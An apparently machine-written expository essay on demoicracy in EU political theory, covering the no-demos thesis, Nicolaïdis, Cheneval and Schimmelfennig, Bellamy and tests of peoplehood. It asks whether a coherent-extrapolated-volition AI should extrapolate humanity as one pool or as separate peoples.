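# Demoicracy: how distinct peoples can govern together, and whether one AI could serve them jointly

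## What demoicracy means and what an extrapolation base is

Demoicracy is government by several peoples who act together but remain separate. The word combines *demoi*, the plural of the Greek *demos* ("people"), with *kratos* ("power"). Political theorists apply it mainly to the European Union (EU), which has a parliament, a court and binding laws but no single people to whom these belong. By demos, they mean a people able to govern itself democratically, whose members decide together and accept the result when they lose a vote.

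Extrapolated volition is a concept from research on how to make very capable AI systems act well. It means what a person or group would want with better information, clearer thinking and time to reflect. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a sufficiently powerful AI should act on people's extrapolated volition rather than on what they ask for. Such an AI needs an extrapolation base, the set of people whose volition it extrapolates. Demoicracy and extrapolated volition both become relevant when millions of people who do not regard themselves as one people have to settle something jointly, and someone has to say what their common will is.

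### The no-demos thesis

The EU has 27 member states. Ministers from their governments sit in the Council, voters in every member state elect the European Parliament, and most EU laws need the agreement of both. The treaties that set up this system can change only if every member state consents. But on many subjects the Council decides ordinary laws by majority, so a government may have to apply a law it voted against. EU law also takes precedence over conflicting national law. In *The democratic legitimacy of the European Union*, the legal philosopher Jaap Hoeksma counts this precedence among the marks of a new kind of organisation.

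Weiler, Haltern and Mayer (1995) asked by what authority Union law binds Europeans in the way that federal law binds Americans. One problem is that even if the Union copied a member state's institutions exactly, each citizen would have less control than before, much as a shareholder's vote counts for less when a company issues new voting shares. Critics also complain that national parliaments have little control over the ministers who make law in Brussels, and that voters cannot remove a European government. Changing the institutions could address some of these problems, but it would do less to answer the no-demos thesis. This is the claim that the EU cannot be a full democracy because there is no single European people, and redesigning the Parliament will not create one.

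The best-known statement of the thesis comes from a court case about the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the EU. On 12 October 1993 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (1993), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, dismissed the complaints against the treaty. Germany ratified it the same day, and the federal government welcomed the ruling as a confirmation of its policies, in a paper that German History in Documents and Images reprints as *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993). The Court was more guarded, stressing in its headnotes that Germany had not submitted to an uncontrollable "automatism" leading to monetary union. Each further step of integration depended either on conditions that parliament could already foresee or on further consent from the government, which parliament could influence. The German parliament, and through it the German people, therefore kept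 some influence over the process.

Weiler and colleagues pieced the argument together from the judgment and from the writings of the thesis's main exponents. In this argument, members of a people are loyal to it because they feel social cohesion, a shared destiny and a common identity. These feelings rest on facts that an observer can check: a common language, history and set of cultural habits, and also common ethnic origin and religion, though German writers have put these last two more discreetly since National Socialism. A minority should accept a majority's decision because both belong to the same people. The thesis holds that Europe has neither the feelings nor the facts, so binding majority decisions at European level lack democratic authority. A stronger European Parliament could make matters worse, since it would weaken the Council, where the member states are represented. Democrats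 may still use the traditional treaty, a bargain on limited subjects that a national parliament approves and that a state can later renounce.

Weiler and colleagues illustrate the point by imagining that Germany absorbs Denmark and offers the Danes full representation in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The Danes would protest. They would be a permanent minority, but the German Greens may be one too, and that alone does not make a parliament illegitimate. On the no-demos view, the Danes can also object that the majority outvoting them is not a majority of Danes, and the same objection applies to the European Parliament.

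The thesis comes in two forms. Fossum, Góra and colleagues (2026), in *The No demos thesis and EU-level representative disconnect*, give the name "hard" to the form just described, in which a people needs a shared history, culture and sense of destiny. Their "soft" form is close to the argument of Dieter Grimm, a German constitutional lawyer, who asked in a 1995 article whether Europe needs a constitution. Grimm started from the things that make a parliament work: parties, associations, and media in which people follow the same arguments. Europe had few of these on a continental scale, and he thought language the biggest obstacle to their growth, because people get their information and take part in politics through language. Language appears in both forms, then, but it does different work. In the hard form it is a sign of who belongs together. For Grimm it is equipment, without which a voter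 in Porto and a voter in Tallinn cannot have the same argument. (Weiler and colleagues use the same labels for another split. Their soft version is the Court's "not yet", which leaves room for a European people later on; their hard version holds that such a people is unrealistic and also undesirable.)

The two forms lead to similar advice, since Grimm did not expect Europe to develop common media and parties in the foreseeable future and so opposed both a European constitution and a stronger Parliament. But different evidence would count against each. Surveys of how people see themselves could count against the hard form, and a 2025 survey by Fossum and colleagues found a weak European people rather than none. Grimm's form would fail if Europeans acquired common media and parties, whatever they felt about their identity.

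Weiler and colleagues agree that there is no European people in the ethnic and cultural sense, but deny that the conclusion follows. Their sharpest argument concerns the Court's "not yet". If only a people of that kind can give laws democratic authority, then a democratic EU would require a European people to replace the existing ones, including the German people, whose loss the Court feared. They trace this dilemma to the assumption that a body with democratic authority must be a state containing one nation. They reply that citizenship and nationality can be separated, so a country may understand its own people in ethnic terms while belonging to a wider union that understands membership in civic terms. This argument directly answers the hard form, but it has less force against Grimm, because a European press and party system could grow up alongside the national ones without replacing any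 existing people.

### How the word changed sides

Demoicracy offers another way out of the dilemma by accepting that Europe has no single people and denying that it needs one. The word originally had a different meaning. In a 1998 essay on whether the EU should become more democratic, the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs used "demoi-cracy" for an arrangement centred on nation-states, in which citizens control the Union only indirectly, through their own governments. He wanted Europe to replace it with a "demos-cracy" with a people of its own. Some who favour a demos-cracy still use both terms. Green European Journal's *European Democracy as a Tool for Social Justice* calls for a "Demos-cracy with demoi-cratic features", in which the Union would redistribute income directly between individuals across borders.

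The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis made "demoicracy" the name of an ideal in two texts from 2003 and 2004. Europe was then debating a constitution. Many members of the convention that drafted it wanted to create the missing European people, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the former German foreign minister Joschka Fischer argued that Europeans could and should forge one. Opponents of integration had adopted the no-demos thesis as a reason to stop. In *The Idea of European Demoicracy* (2012), Nicolaïdis recalls answering both camps that the Court had the facts right, "but so what?" She argued that several peoples can found a political order together, and that Frenchmen need not first become "Euromen" the way peasants had once become Frenchmen.

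Her definition is the standard one. The members of the union are peoples, meaning both the states and their individual citizens, and they "govern together but not as one". They govern together because they share real power and must open their political systems to one another, which goes further than neighbours trading promises. They do not govern as one because there is no single European electorate whose majority settles everything. A Portuguese citizen takes part in the Union twice, through a state that has already added up Portuguese interests and as an individual who may disagree with how it did so. Revista IDEES's *Recuperar el control* gives a simpler definition, in which different peoples govern jointly and exercise mutual control. It concludes that the way to reconnect citizens with EU decisions is to strengthen national parliaments rather than the European one.

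Nicolaïdis places demoicracy between national sovereignty and a federal Europe, and opposes it to both. In her account, supporters of both models assume that democracy needs a single people and that the borders of the people and the polity must match. Supporters of national sovereignty find that people in the nation, while federalists hope to find it in Europe.

| | Treaty among sovereign states | Demoicracy | Federal state |
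|---|---|---|---|
| Home of democracy | Each nation-state | Each member people, and the decisions they take jointly | A single European people, existing or in the making |
| Shared powers | Narrow and contractual | Substantial, but members delegate them for a purpose and can in principle take them back | Permanent, under a constitution that stands above the parts |
| Leaving | A state renounces the treaty | A right that members should be able to use | A threat to the whole |
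| Bond between members | The bargain itself | Mutual recognition of institutions, histories and practices | A common political identity |

Nicolaïdis's position, in the middle column, combines parts of the other two. Like the defenders of sovereignty, she keeps elected national institutions at the centre. Like the federalists, she accepts that the Union may bind a state that voted no, and she thinks this can improve national democracy, for instance by protecting rights. She differs from the federalists on why the common powers exist. She sees them as tools, and she thinks a people that no longer wants them may leave the Union.

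Whether demoicracy is a distinct form of government is open to argument. Fossum and colleagues suspect that the more its supporters try to base this halfway position on principles, the more they end up justifying the EU as it stands. Nicolaïdis did mean the idea partly as praise. She calls the EU a "demoicracy-in-the-making" and finds the Treaty of Rome of 1957 almost a model of the type. But she also holds that demoicracy requires more of governments than the usual reforms do, because getting national parliaments to cooperate with one another can be harder than handing powers to the European Parliament. This partly answers the charge, since existing practice can fall short of her standard. However, her definition is too general to determine exactly when the EU does so, and she says herself that she offers only the outlines of a theory.

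### Extrapolated volition

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of someone who asks a friend to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds none but sees some lemonade, and brings it after judging that a slightly better-informed version of the person, who knew what the refrigerator held, would ask for it. This is the simplest case, in which the person only lacks information. Someone bent on revenge against another family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a society over time, and someone who campaigns against green shoes might stop after seeing how much of the campaign came from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

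Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but not help him. Yudkowsky calls the request for A Fred's decision and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants B.

Yudkowsky named three quantities to describe the gap between decision and volition. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, Fred would agree at once. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. "Spread" is how far the extrapolation fails to settle on one answer, and "muddle" is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. These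 quantities matter because the method is easy to abuse. Yudkowsky warned that one human being should not extrapolate another beyond the point where the other would readily agree, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought a different rule might suit an AI that could model minds far better than people can. The whole proposal depends on that ability, and he said he would trust no design until he saw it work.

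For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should start from coherent extrapolated volition, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". Because the volition must be coherent, the AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly object, and it leaves the matter open where they diverge. In Arbital's illustration, the AI should prevent another AI from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone would object to that, but it should not intervene over pizza toppings, on which people's wishes would not converge. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent.

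Yudkowsky also meant the extrapolation as a starting point. It would first work out what procedure people would want on reflection, which might be a legislature, a constitution or no such AI at all. This leaves less for the programmers to decide, but they still choose whose wishes to extrapolate first.

### One pool or several peoples

That choice is called the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper uses all living people as the base, though it doesn't use the phrase. Arbital uses the phrase and specifies that the base includes small children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead, other mammals, and any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, unless the living would decide on reflection to include them.

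Two extrapolation bases with the same members can still differ in structure. In a pooled base, the AI groups all individuals together and ignores which people each belongs to. With separate bases, it extrapolates each people on its own and keeps the results separate until a joint decision is needed. Yudkowsky chose the pool, largely to be fair and to avoid building in mistakes. He remarked that the initial process would not mention national disputes such as whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. He also considered extrapolating each individual separately, but rejected it as a starting point. Dividing humanity into peoples lies between that option and the pool.

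The structure affects what the AI computes as well as how it adds up the answers. "Had grown up farther together" means the AI has to model people influencing one another as they learn and argue. In the pool, a Dane would reflect alongside all of humanity. With separate bases, the Dane might reflect mainly among other Danes and could end up with different wishes. *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about rules for artificial superintelligence, argues that the idea needs a mechanism to turn the opinions of multitudes into a "we", and that Yudkowsky left it ambiguous how to build one. The dispute over the European demos has also been about that word for thirty years.

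The EU theorists wrote about peoples who have governments, newspapers and the power to refuse, whereas an extrapolated people exists only as a machine's estimate of what real people would come to want. Nicolaïdis was wary even of applying demoicracy to other continents, because she thought the EU was the product of a unique history and disliked the habit of treating Europe as a model for the world. Each part of the theory therefore needs its own defence when it is applied to an extrapolation base. The Danes in the Bundestag had full representation and still had a complaint. If an AI gives every Dane an equal place in a pool of eight billion, do the Danes have the same complaint against it, or does the complaint disappear once everyone has had time to reflect?

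## Reasons for keeping the peoples separate

The Danes in the imagined Bundestag can vote, stand for office and make speeches, so anyone who sides with them has to explain what they still lack. Kalypso Nicolaïdis finds the explanation in the history of European war. Francis Cheneval and Frank Schimmelfennig, a philosopher and a political scientist in Zurich, look for it in an imagined contract. Richard Bellamy, a political theorist in London, argues from the conditions under which a vote gives some people authority over others. All of them have to answer those who believe that only individuals matter morally and therefore see no reason to count a people in addition to its members.

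### What Europeans wanted to escape

Nicolaïdis starts from evils rather than ideals. People often agree that something is terrible long before they agree on what would be good, and she cites the philosopher Avishai Margalit's view that removing painful evils is more urgent than creating benefits. For the founders of the EU the evil was war, and behind war she sees two "anti-values": the will to subordinate other peoples and the refusal to recognise them. Each has an opposite, and the opposites are her norms. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

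1. Europe's wars grew out of attempts to subordinate other peoples and refusals to recognise them.
2. A union that exists to end such wars should rule out both.
3. Subordination returns if a strong member or a common centre gains arbitrary power over the rest. Merging the peoples into one denies recognition to each.
4. So the peoples should stay separate, free from one another's arbitrary power and open to one another.

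Non-domination, the norm opposed to subordination, comes from republican political theory, particularly the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave with a kind master may go for years without interference and still be unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. Nicolaïdis applies this idea to peoples. At first the danger came from large states such as France and Germany, and the remedy was a balance of power between states. As the threat of war receded, the remedy became a system of checks inside common institutions. But these institutions can dominate too, since a permanent majority may capture them. During the euro crisis, she warned Europeans against both a federal state and empires, "be they that of Charlemagne or of Angela Merkel". She wants to curb the arbitrary use of power rather than abolish power, and she holds that a people's consent to the union must remain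 reversible. She acknowledges but does not solve the problem that restraining a strong member may take a strong centre, in which case preventing one kind of domination means accepting some of the other.

She regards the norm of mutual recognition as the essence of demoicracy. It requires more than toleration, because people can tolerate neighbours they know nothing about. Citizens need some curiosity about their neighbours' politics, and they should be able to defend their own decisions from a standpoint those neighbours might share. Her example is the rule that lets EU citizens use one another's consulates outside the Union, so that a Spaniard abroad can be treated in some ways as an Italian. She concedes that recognition also has uses she would not welcome, as when governments recognise one another's coercive measures against individuals.

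Her two norms can also conflict. In *Models of Demoicracy*, the legal scholar Robert Schütze considers people who never leave their own country. Their parliament has reached a compromise between consumers and business, but a duty of recognition then obliges them to admit goods made under another country's weaker rules. He asks why they should accept this if the aim is non-domination, and he thinks Nicolaïdis cannot answer from within her own theory. She could reply that their country agreed to the duty and can leave the union. That is a fair reply for the country, but a weaker one for a citizen who opposed the agreement and does not want the country to leave.

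Her method, which she calls "normative inductive", raises a further worry. She looks for principles in the bargains Europeans have actually struck, rather than deducing them from scratch, because decades of argument between large and small states, or between left and right, may have produced better balances than a scholar could invent. She herself raises the risk that a theory drawn from one case and then used to judge the same case may be circular. For example, an observer might see ministers seeking consensus, infer that consensus is a norm of the Union, and then praise the Union for meeting it.

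She has three safeguards. She selects only norms that fit the idea of a third way between nation-state and federation. She assumes that the EU contains pathologies and unused possibilities as well as achievements. And she gives a bargain moral weight only if procedures that push towards compromise have sufficiently offset the parties' differences in power. The third safeguard matters most because it lets her reject a settlement that a creditor state dictated to a debtor. But nobody can apply it without already knowing how large a difference in power is too large. The principle of non-domination therefore needs a justification from outside the record of European bargains. Pettit's republicanism offers independent support, but it was a theory about persons, so her case depends on whether a people can be dominated in a sense that matters morally.

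### One contract for citizens and peoples

In *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011) wanted a standard that came neither from the EU's own practice nor from any national model of democracy, so they adapted a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's "original position", people choose the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know whether they will be rich or poor, gifted or not, so they cannot tailor the rules to suit themselves. Rawls used this device to have representatives of citizens choose principles for a single society. He also used it to have representatives of peoples choose principles for relations between societies, without knowing how large or powerful their own people is.

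Cheneval and Schimmelfennig put two kinds of representative behind one veil of ignorance. Some speak for citizens and others for "statespeoples", meaning the citizens of a state organised as a people. All of them already accept human rights, the rule of law, the separation of powers and the recognition of minorities, and they keep their treaties. Their countries are in close contact and have reasons to govern some matters jointly. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig arrive at seven principles for a joint government that both kinds of representative could accept.

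| Principle | What the representatives agree | Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's verdict on the EU in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control over membership and basic rules | Each people decides for itself whether to join, stay or accept new basic rules. Its government or parliament cannot decide this alone, and nor can other states or outside voters. | Good, though some countries hold binding referendums on treaties while others, such as Germany, leave ratification to parliament |
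| 2. No discrimination | A member that gives a special right to one member people, or to its citizens, gives it to all. | Good, but newer members had to meet stricter standards on minorities than older ones |
| 3. Reciprocal rights across borders | Since citizens may leave their own state, other members must let them in and gradually restore their full rights. | A model, despite laggards: Belgium gave other EU citizens the local vote only in 1998, after the Commission took it to court |
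| 4. Equal legislative rights | Citizens and peoples have an equal part in making the common laws. | Improving, but many national parliaments have little control over their ministers |
| 5. Priority of common law | Common law prevails within agreed limits, and the highest court gives peoples and citizens equal representation. | Good, with national constitutional courts sharing the work of guarding sovereignty |
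| 6. Fairness between languages | A people may limit public schooling and information to its recognised languages. Common institutions use every member's official language or, if there are too many, one shared language that all help pay to learn. | Broadly in line |
| 7. Priority to the poorest people | Economic inequalities between peoples must bring the greatest possible benefit to the poorest. | Good until the crisis that began in 2007, since poorer members were growing faster |

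The theory goes well beyond a treaty between governments. The representatives commit their peoples to admitting one another's citizens and to caring about the growth of the poorest member, although principle 7 does not require transfers to a country whose own policies caused its decline. The authors find the worst failings in the member states, because a minister who votes in Brussels without parliamentary scrutiny does not represent a people in the required sense. In a later summary, Cheneval and Schimmelfennig cut the list to four main principles and left out movement across borders, language and economic inequality.

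### Equality of persons against equality of peoples

Principle 4 contains an acknowledged conflict between the equality of persons and the equality of peoples. Let *n* be the number of persons in a people and *w* the weight of that people's vote. Persons have equal weight only if *w*/*n* is the same for every people, and peoples have equal weight only if *w* is the same for every people. Both conditions can hold only if all the peoples are the same size.

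Real peoples differ in size. If a people of 80 million and a people of 500,000, about the sizes of Germany and Malta, each have one vote, a person in the smaller people has 160 times the weight of a person in the larger one. If every person has one vote, the smaller people has about 0.6 per cent of the total, and the larger one never needs to consult it. The United States Senate gives every state two seats, and Schütze calculates that senators from the 25 least populous states, which have less than 17 per cent of Americans, can block any federal law.

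Cheneval and Schimmelfennig treat the conflict as a permanent fact, which they call the circumstances of demoicracy. People claim political rights both as individuals and through groups that help them protect their freedom. Denying either claim would only assume the problem away, just as assuming unlimited wealth would remove the problem of distributing it. They ask what each side could accept behind the veil of ignorance. Citizens' representatives would refuse to leave all common law to delegates of states, since citizens would then have no political rights at the joint level. Peoples' representatives would refuse to decide by a simple majority of all citizens, since their own people might turn out to be the small one. Both sides therefore agree that every law must take account of citizens and peoples, either through two linked chambers or through two ways of counting the same vote. Neither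 side may dominate, and a proposal fails if they cannot compromise.

Their argument has two merits. It explains why the EU has a directly elected parliament, which is puzzling if the Union is only a tool that governments use to manage their common business. They also acknowledge that any actual formula will be a compromise between two sound claims. The drawback is that requiring two kinds of consent makes the status quo harder to change, even for people who do badly under it.

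The weak point is the decision about who is represented. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig presuppose that peoples are equal, as a condition of fairness in setting up the choice, and they say that listing this equality among the results would be circular. The device therefore shows what follows if peoples have equal standing, but it cannot show that they do. A critic who thinks only persons matter would exclude the peoples' representatives.

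Even if only individuals, and not peoples, were represented behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, they might choose some protection for small peoples. A person who does not know whether she will be German or Maltese has reason to protect herself against belonging to a group that always loses. If she went by the odds, she would want only modest protection, because she is 160 times more likely to be German. But Rawls told his parties to ignore the odds and guard against the worst outcome, which could plausibly be getting outvoted forever on everything. It is much harder to see why individuals would give all peoples equal weight, whatever their size.

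### Self-government inside existing peoples

Bellamy (2013), in *An ever closer union among the peoples of Europe*, begins with the difference between justice and legitimacy. A citizen may think a tax unjust and still have reason to pay it while campaigning for its repeal, provided that the government which imposed it is legitimate. His argument concerns what makes a government legitimate:

1. A government may coerce people only through procedures they accept, and for purposes that answer to their needs and values.
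2. Modern citizens disagree about what is good and just, so only democratic procedures can meet this condition, and those procedures must visibly treat everyone's views and interests with equal concern.
3. Majority voting does this only among people who have roughly equal stakes in the decisions as a whole, see themselves as one public and do not live in closed camps.
4. Existing democratic peoples meet these requirements to some degree, and Europeans taken together do not.
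5. A union that governed Europeans as one people would therefore lose legitimacy, so it should answer to the separate peoples through their own representatives.

Equal stakes matter because equal votes can be unfair without them. If a decision will close one town's harbour and hardly affect another town, a majority vote across both towns is a poor way to make it. Bellamy expects gains and losses to even out over many issues and many years rather than on each issue. This is more likely among people who depend on the same schools, taxes and pensions.

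Bellamy adds that peoples need common rules to stay free at home, because a people can lose control of its affairs without being invaded. An upstream state may pollute the river that a downstream state has paid to clean, a large economy may dictate terms of trade, or a company may threaten to leave unless parliament lowers taxes. A government in this position answers to outsiders, which harms its own citizens. Bellamy sets four requirements for a union that makes common rules. Its members must be representative democracies, they must control it jointly and equally on behalf of their peoples, they must not discriminate against one another's citizens, and membership must be voluntary.

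Bellamy gives national parliaments the central role in joint control. Governments usually face fewer constraints abroad than at home, and European questions seldom decide national elections, so a minister in the Council can easily lose touch with what voters want. A national parliament can correct this if it receives draft EU laws, questions the minister and objects when the Union takes on too much. In *A Republican Europe of States* (2019), he attributes the EU's democratic failings to a "disconnect" inside the member states rather than to a deficit in the European institutions.

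A line of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice illustrates the damage Bellamy fears. In the *Laval* case of 2007, which arose when a Latvian building firm sent workers to Sweden, the Court put the freedom to provide services across borders ahead of Swedish unions' action to win a collective agreement. Bellamy objects that such rulings weaken democracy at home by upsetting a balance between labour and capital that citizens had negotiated there, without creating a European body in which anyone could negotiate a new one.

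Bellamy's critics challenge the third and fourth premises. Bellamy takes the idea of equal stakes partly from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano. The philosopher Cindy Holder objects to Christiano that the ties between people are often deliberate, and that some exist because one group arranged them to empower itself and marginalise others. It would be odd if a conquest that tied people's interests together thereby gave the resulting state a moral claim to decide for them. *Free states for free citizens* objects to the special place that arguments like Bellamy's give to statehood, and proposes a republicanism in which citizens belong to several polities of different kinds.

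Bellamy's premises also support claims to self-government by peoples within existing states, which is more than his argument needs. As Revista IDEES observes, the reasoning that treats a stronger European Parliament as a loss of control for the member peoples has also led national minorities to demand devolution and even secession. His conditions can be met to varying degrees. They can show that Portugal is a better unit of self-government than Europe, but not that Spain is a better one than Catalonia.

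### If only persons matter

In *The Normative Status of Peoples*, Scherz asks whether the standing of a people rests on collective self-determination or on individual autonomy. Someone who chooses individual autonomy can use it to argue against all three theories. Only persons can suffer or lose their freedom, so a decision that gives every person equal weight has considered everyone who matters. If it also counts peoples, it gives some persons more weight because they were born into a small group. A people can also mistreat its own members, and giving it a separate voice strengthens whoever speaks in its name.

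One reply is that counting persons is not enough, even if only persons matter. *Social groups and normative individualism* distinguishes the claim that individual persons are the ultimate source of value from the claim that we should look only at individual persons when we evaluate something. The first can be true even if the second is false. A language, for instance, has value because of what it does for its speakers, but nobody could discover that it was dying by checking how well off each speaker was. Self-government may be a good of the same kind. It benefits persons, but they can have it only together, and a tally of individual votes will not show whether they have it.

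Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig (2015), in *Demoi-cracy in the European Union*, understand self-determination as individuals affirming their own political institutions, though not necessarily every law those institutions pass. If an empire annexes a colony and gives every inhabitant an equal vote in the imperial parliament, it counts everyone equally but still wrongs the colonised, because they never accepted that parliament. An individualist can recognise this wrong because it is done to persons. This seems to me the best account of what the Danes lack in the Bundestag.

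 They have votes, but in institutions that they did not choose and do not regard as theirs.

The reply supports a people's right to refuse membership, reject new basic rules and leave, since those are the points at which people affirm institutions or decline to. But it does not show that Malta should have as much weight as Germany when both vote on an ordinary law. It also depends on people actually affirming their institutions. An AI's prediction that the Danes would accept the Bundestag after long reflection would therefore not make it their institution.

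Cheneval and colleagues also try to shift the burden of proof. Every existing people came about undemocratically, through war, marriage or accident, and no theory explains how a people could have voted itself into existence, because someone would first have had to decide who could vote. A critic who wants to count all Europeans in one pool also draws a boundary, one no more democratic in origin than the border between Germany and Denmark. This argument works well against a single European people, but less well against a pool of all humanity, which excludes no living person and so has no border of that kind to justify.

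Bellamy's answer to the individualist also starts from individuals. He values separate peoples because they let each citizen share control of the government on equal terms, and he would say that an equal vote among strangers with unequal stakes does not give them that equal control. His case depends on social facts, so his reason for keeping Europeans apart would no longer hold if they came to share stakes, sympathies and a public debate.

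*Political liberalism and the recognition of peoples* (2010) rejects the individualist's premise. It argues that classical liberals such as Kant and Mill assumed persons are "prior to their ends", so that who someone is does not depend on any particular community or purpose. The essay favours a liberalism based on toleration, which drops this assumption and allows for collective rights of peoples. This removes the objection, but it makes conflicts between a people and its dissenting members harder to settle, because both now have claims of their own. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig limit these conflicts by balancing only political rights. A people's standing may reduce the weight of someone's vote, but it may not override that person's fundamental rights. Nicolaïdis prefers a less sharp distinction between peoples and persons. She sees a people as both a collective body and a network of individuals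 with rights, and thinks the theory should have room for someone who belongs to several peoples or to none.

An individualist can therefore accept much of demoicracy: the right to refuse and to leave, strong national parliaments, and some extra weight for groups that would otherwise always lose. The remaining dispute is over Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's claim that differences in size cannot affect the equal status of peoples. No argument that starts from individuals alone reaches that conclusion.

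### How far the theories reach

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig confine their theory to liberal democratic peoples because the duty to extend rights across borders presupposes that each member already recognises such rights at home. They regard the EU as the form of government to expect wherever neighbouring liberal democracies depend heavily on one another, so similar unions could arise elsewhere.

Nicolaïdis is wary of applying the idea of demoicracy to other continents, though she allows that other demoicracies may have existed and that more may emerge. She argues that only in Europe have established nation-states jointly set out to tame their own nationalism while a powerful ally guaranteed their security. Holding Europe up as a model also reminds her of empire, when European powers judged other societies by a "standard of civilisation". She suggests that other regions might share the search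 for a balance between the one and the many, rather than the particular form that Europeans found.

Bellamy limits what a demoicracy may do as well as who may join. He calls it a way of regulating relations between states, with a narrower scope than democracy. It suits agreements from which every people gains, such as fishing quotas that keep the stock alive. It is badly suited to taking from one people to give to another, which in his view requires the solidarity of a single people. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's seventh principle is in tension with this, since it makes the prospects of the poorest people a concern of all the peoples.

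These limits matter for an extrapolation base that covers the whole world, because many of the people in it live under governments that would fail the democratic test, and its peoples do not share Europe's history. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig concede that even among democracies, contract theory, including Rawls's version, cannot determine who the peoples are. Before the veil of ignorance comes down, someone has to decide which groups may send representatives. The Estonians, who have a state, can send them, while the much more numerous Catalans cannot.

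## What counts as a people and whether it has a will

A union that lets Estonians speak as a people, but not Catalans, needs some test of what a people is. Political theorists have proposed tests based on a shared culture and language, working institutions of self-government, the capacity to act as one agent, and a representative whose authority turns a crowd into a people. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, distinguishes four versions of the argument that the world cannot have a democracy because it has no demos, each using a different account of the demos. She finds that none of them succeeds.

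### Culture, institutions, agency and representation

The hard form of the no-demos thesis relies on the cultural test. An advantage of this test is that a group can pass it without having a state. But culture and language come in degrees, and they match political peoples poorly. The Swiss govern themselves in four languages, while Germans and Austrians share a language but have separate parliaments.

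A shared culture also does not show that a group should decide a particular matter together. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, contrast shared identity with "affectedness", the principle that everyone whom a decision may affect should take part in it. For greenhouse gases, affectedness includes almost everyone in the world, while shared identity picks out much smaller groups. The philosopher Will Kymlicka holds that people share a fate only if they care about one another's fate and want to share it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin replies that our attachments are morally arbitrary, and that a common history matters only because it ties people's interests together. Supporters of affectedness can try to widen people's sympathies, while supporters of shared identity can try to reduce the effects that countries have on one another, for instance by trading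 less. Both strategies have limits, since governments cannot simply produce fellow feeling and carbon dioxide crosses borders even when countries trade less.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig put more weight on institutions, defining a demos as a political community with a shared purpose and the institutions needed for self-government. Europe as a whole fits this definition poorly. Its parties are loose federations of national ones, and voters in European elections mostly choose between national parties on national issues. Cross-border debates tend to be brief and confined to elites. National peoples, by contrast, have schools, newspapers and parties that reproduce them in each generation. But an institutional test favors peoples who already have institutions. Franco's dictatorship abolished Catalan self-government, and it seems odd to say that this made the Catalans less of a people.

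List and Koenig-Archibugi think the debate about what makes a demos focuses too much on who belongs and too little on whether the group could act. They define an agent as something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its preferences. Dogs and companies are agents by this definition, and thermostats are at a stretch. Strangers in a subway carriage are not one agent, but they could become one by organising themselves. On their account, a demos is a group of people, picked out by a suitable membership rule, that could in principle organise itself democratically into a state-like agent.

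On List and Koenig-Archibugi's test, a collection of individuals can count as a people before it has organised itself as a democratic agent, provided it could do so in circumstances reachable from the present ones. The population of a stable democracy passes easily, while that of Yugoslavia failed as the country broke up. List and Koenig-Archibugi leave open whether Europeans pass, but say they are closer to it than they were a hundred years ago. The test makes peoplehood depend less on ancestry and more on whether a group can decide and act. It is also permissive, because overlapping groups can all pass it. If Catalans could form a democratic agent and Spaniards already do, the test does not determine which of them should decide. List and Koenig-Archibugi accept this, and treat membership as a separate moral question.

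On the representation view, a people need not exist before its government. *Models of Demoicracy* (Schütze 2020) takes this idea from the social contract tradition. In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a multitude forms a commonwealth when its members agree, each with every other, to let one man or assembly represent them all. Schütze thinks that representing Europeans together in the European Parliament could likewise eventually help create the "we-feeling" that critics say must come first.

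British history suggests that a common parliament can help to make a people, but may also fail to do so. The treaty of 1707 put the English and the Scots under one parliament, and so created a British people in constitutional law. Schütze cites the jurist A. V. Dicey and the historian R. S. Rait, who thought that the inhabitants came to feel like one people only by about 1805, and even then remained English and Scottish as well. Ireland joined the same parliament about a century after Scotland, and most of it left in the early twentieth century after a war of independence. By Schütze's figures, Scotland and Ireland both entered with roughly half the seats that their populations would have earned, so the number of seats does not explain the different outcomes.

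A rough application of the four tests gives these results:

| Test | Estonians | Catalans | Europeans together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared culture and language | Pass, with a large Russian-speaking minority | Pass, though many also speak Spanish at home | Fail |
| Institutions of self-government | Pass | Largely pass: a parliament, schools, media and parties of their own | Partly: a parliament and court, but weak common parties and media |
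| Capacity for democratic agency | Pass | Probably pass, despite deep division over independence | Disputed |
| Common representation | Pass | Pass within Spain, through the Catalan parliament | Partly, through the European Parliament |

The Catalans do well on every test. Their lack of a separate voice in the Union therefore needs some other explanation.

### Why a vote cannot settle who belongs

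A referendum cannot settle whether a group is a people without assuming an answer, because someone must first decide who can vote. Suppose Spain held a referendum on whether the Catalans are a separate people with a right to decide their own future. Allowing only residents of Catalonia to vote would already treat them as a body entitled to decide, while allowing all Spaniards to vote would already treat the Catalans as part of a larger people. An earlier referendum on who may vote would have the same problem, because someone would have to decide who could vote in that one too.

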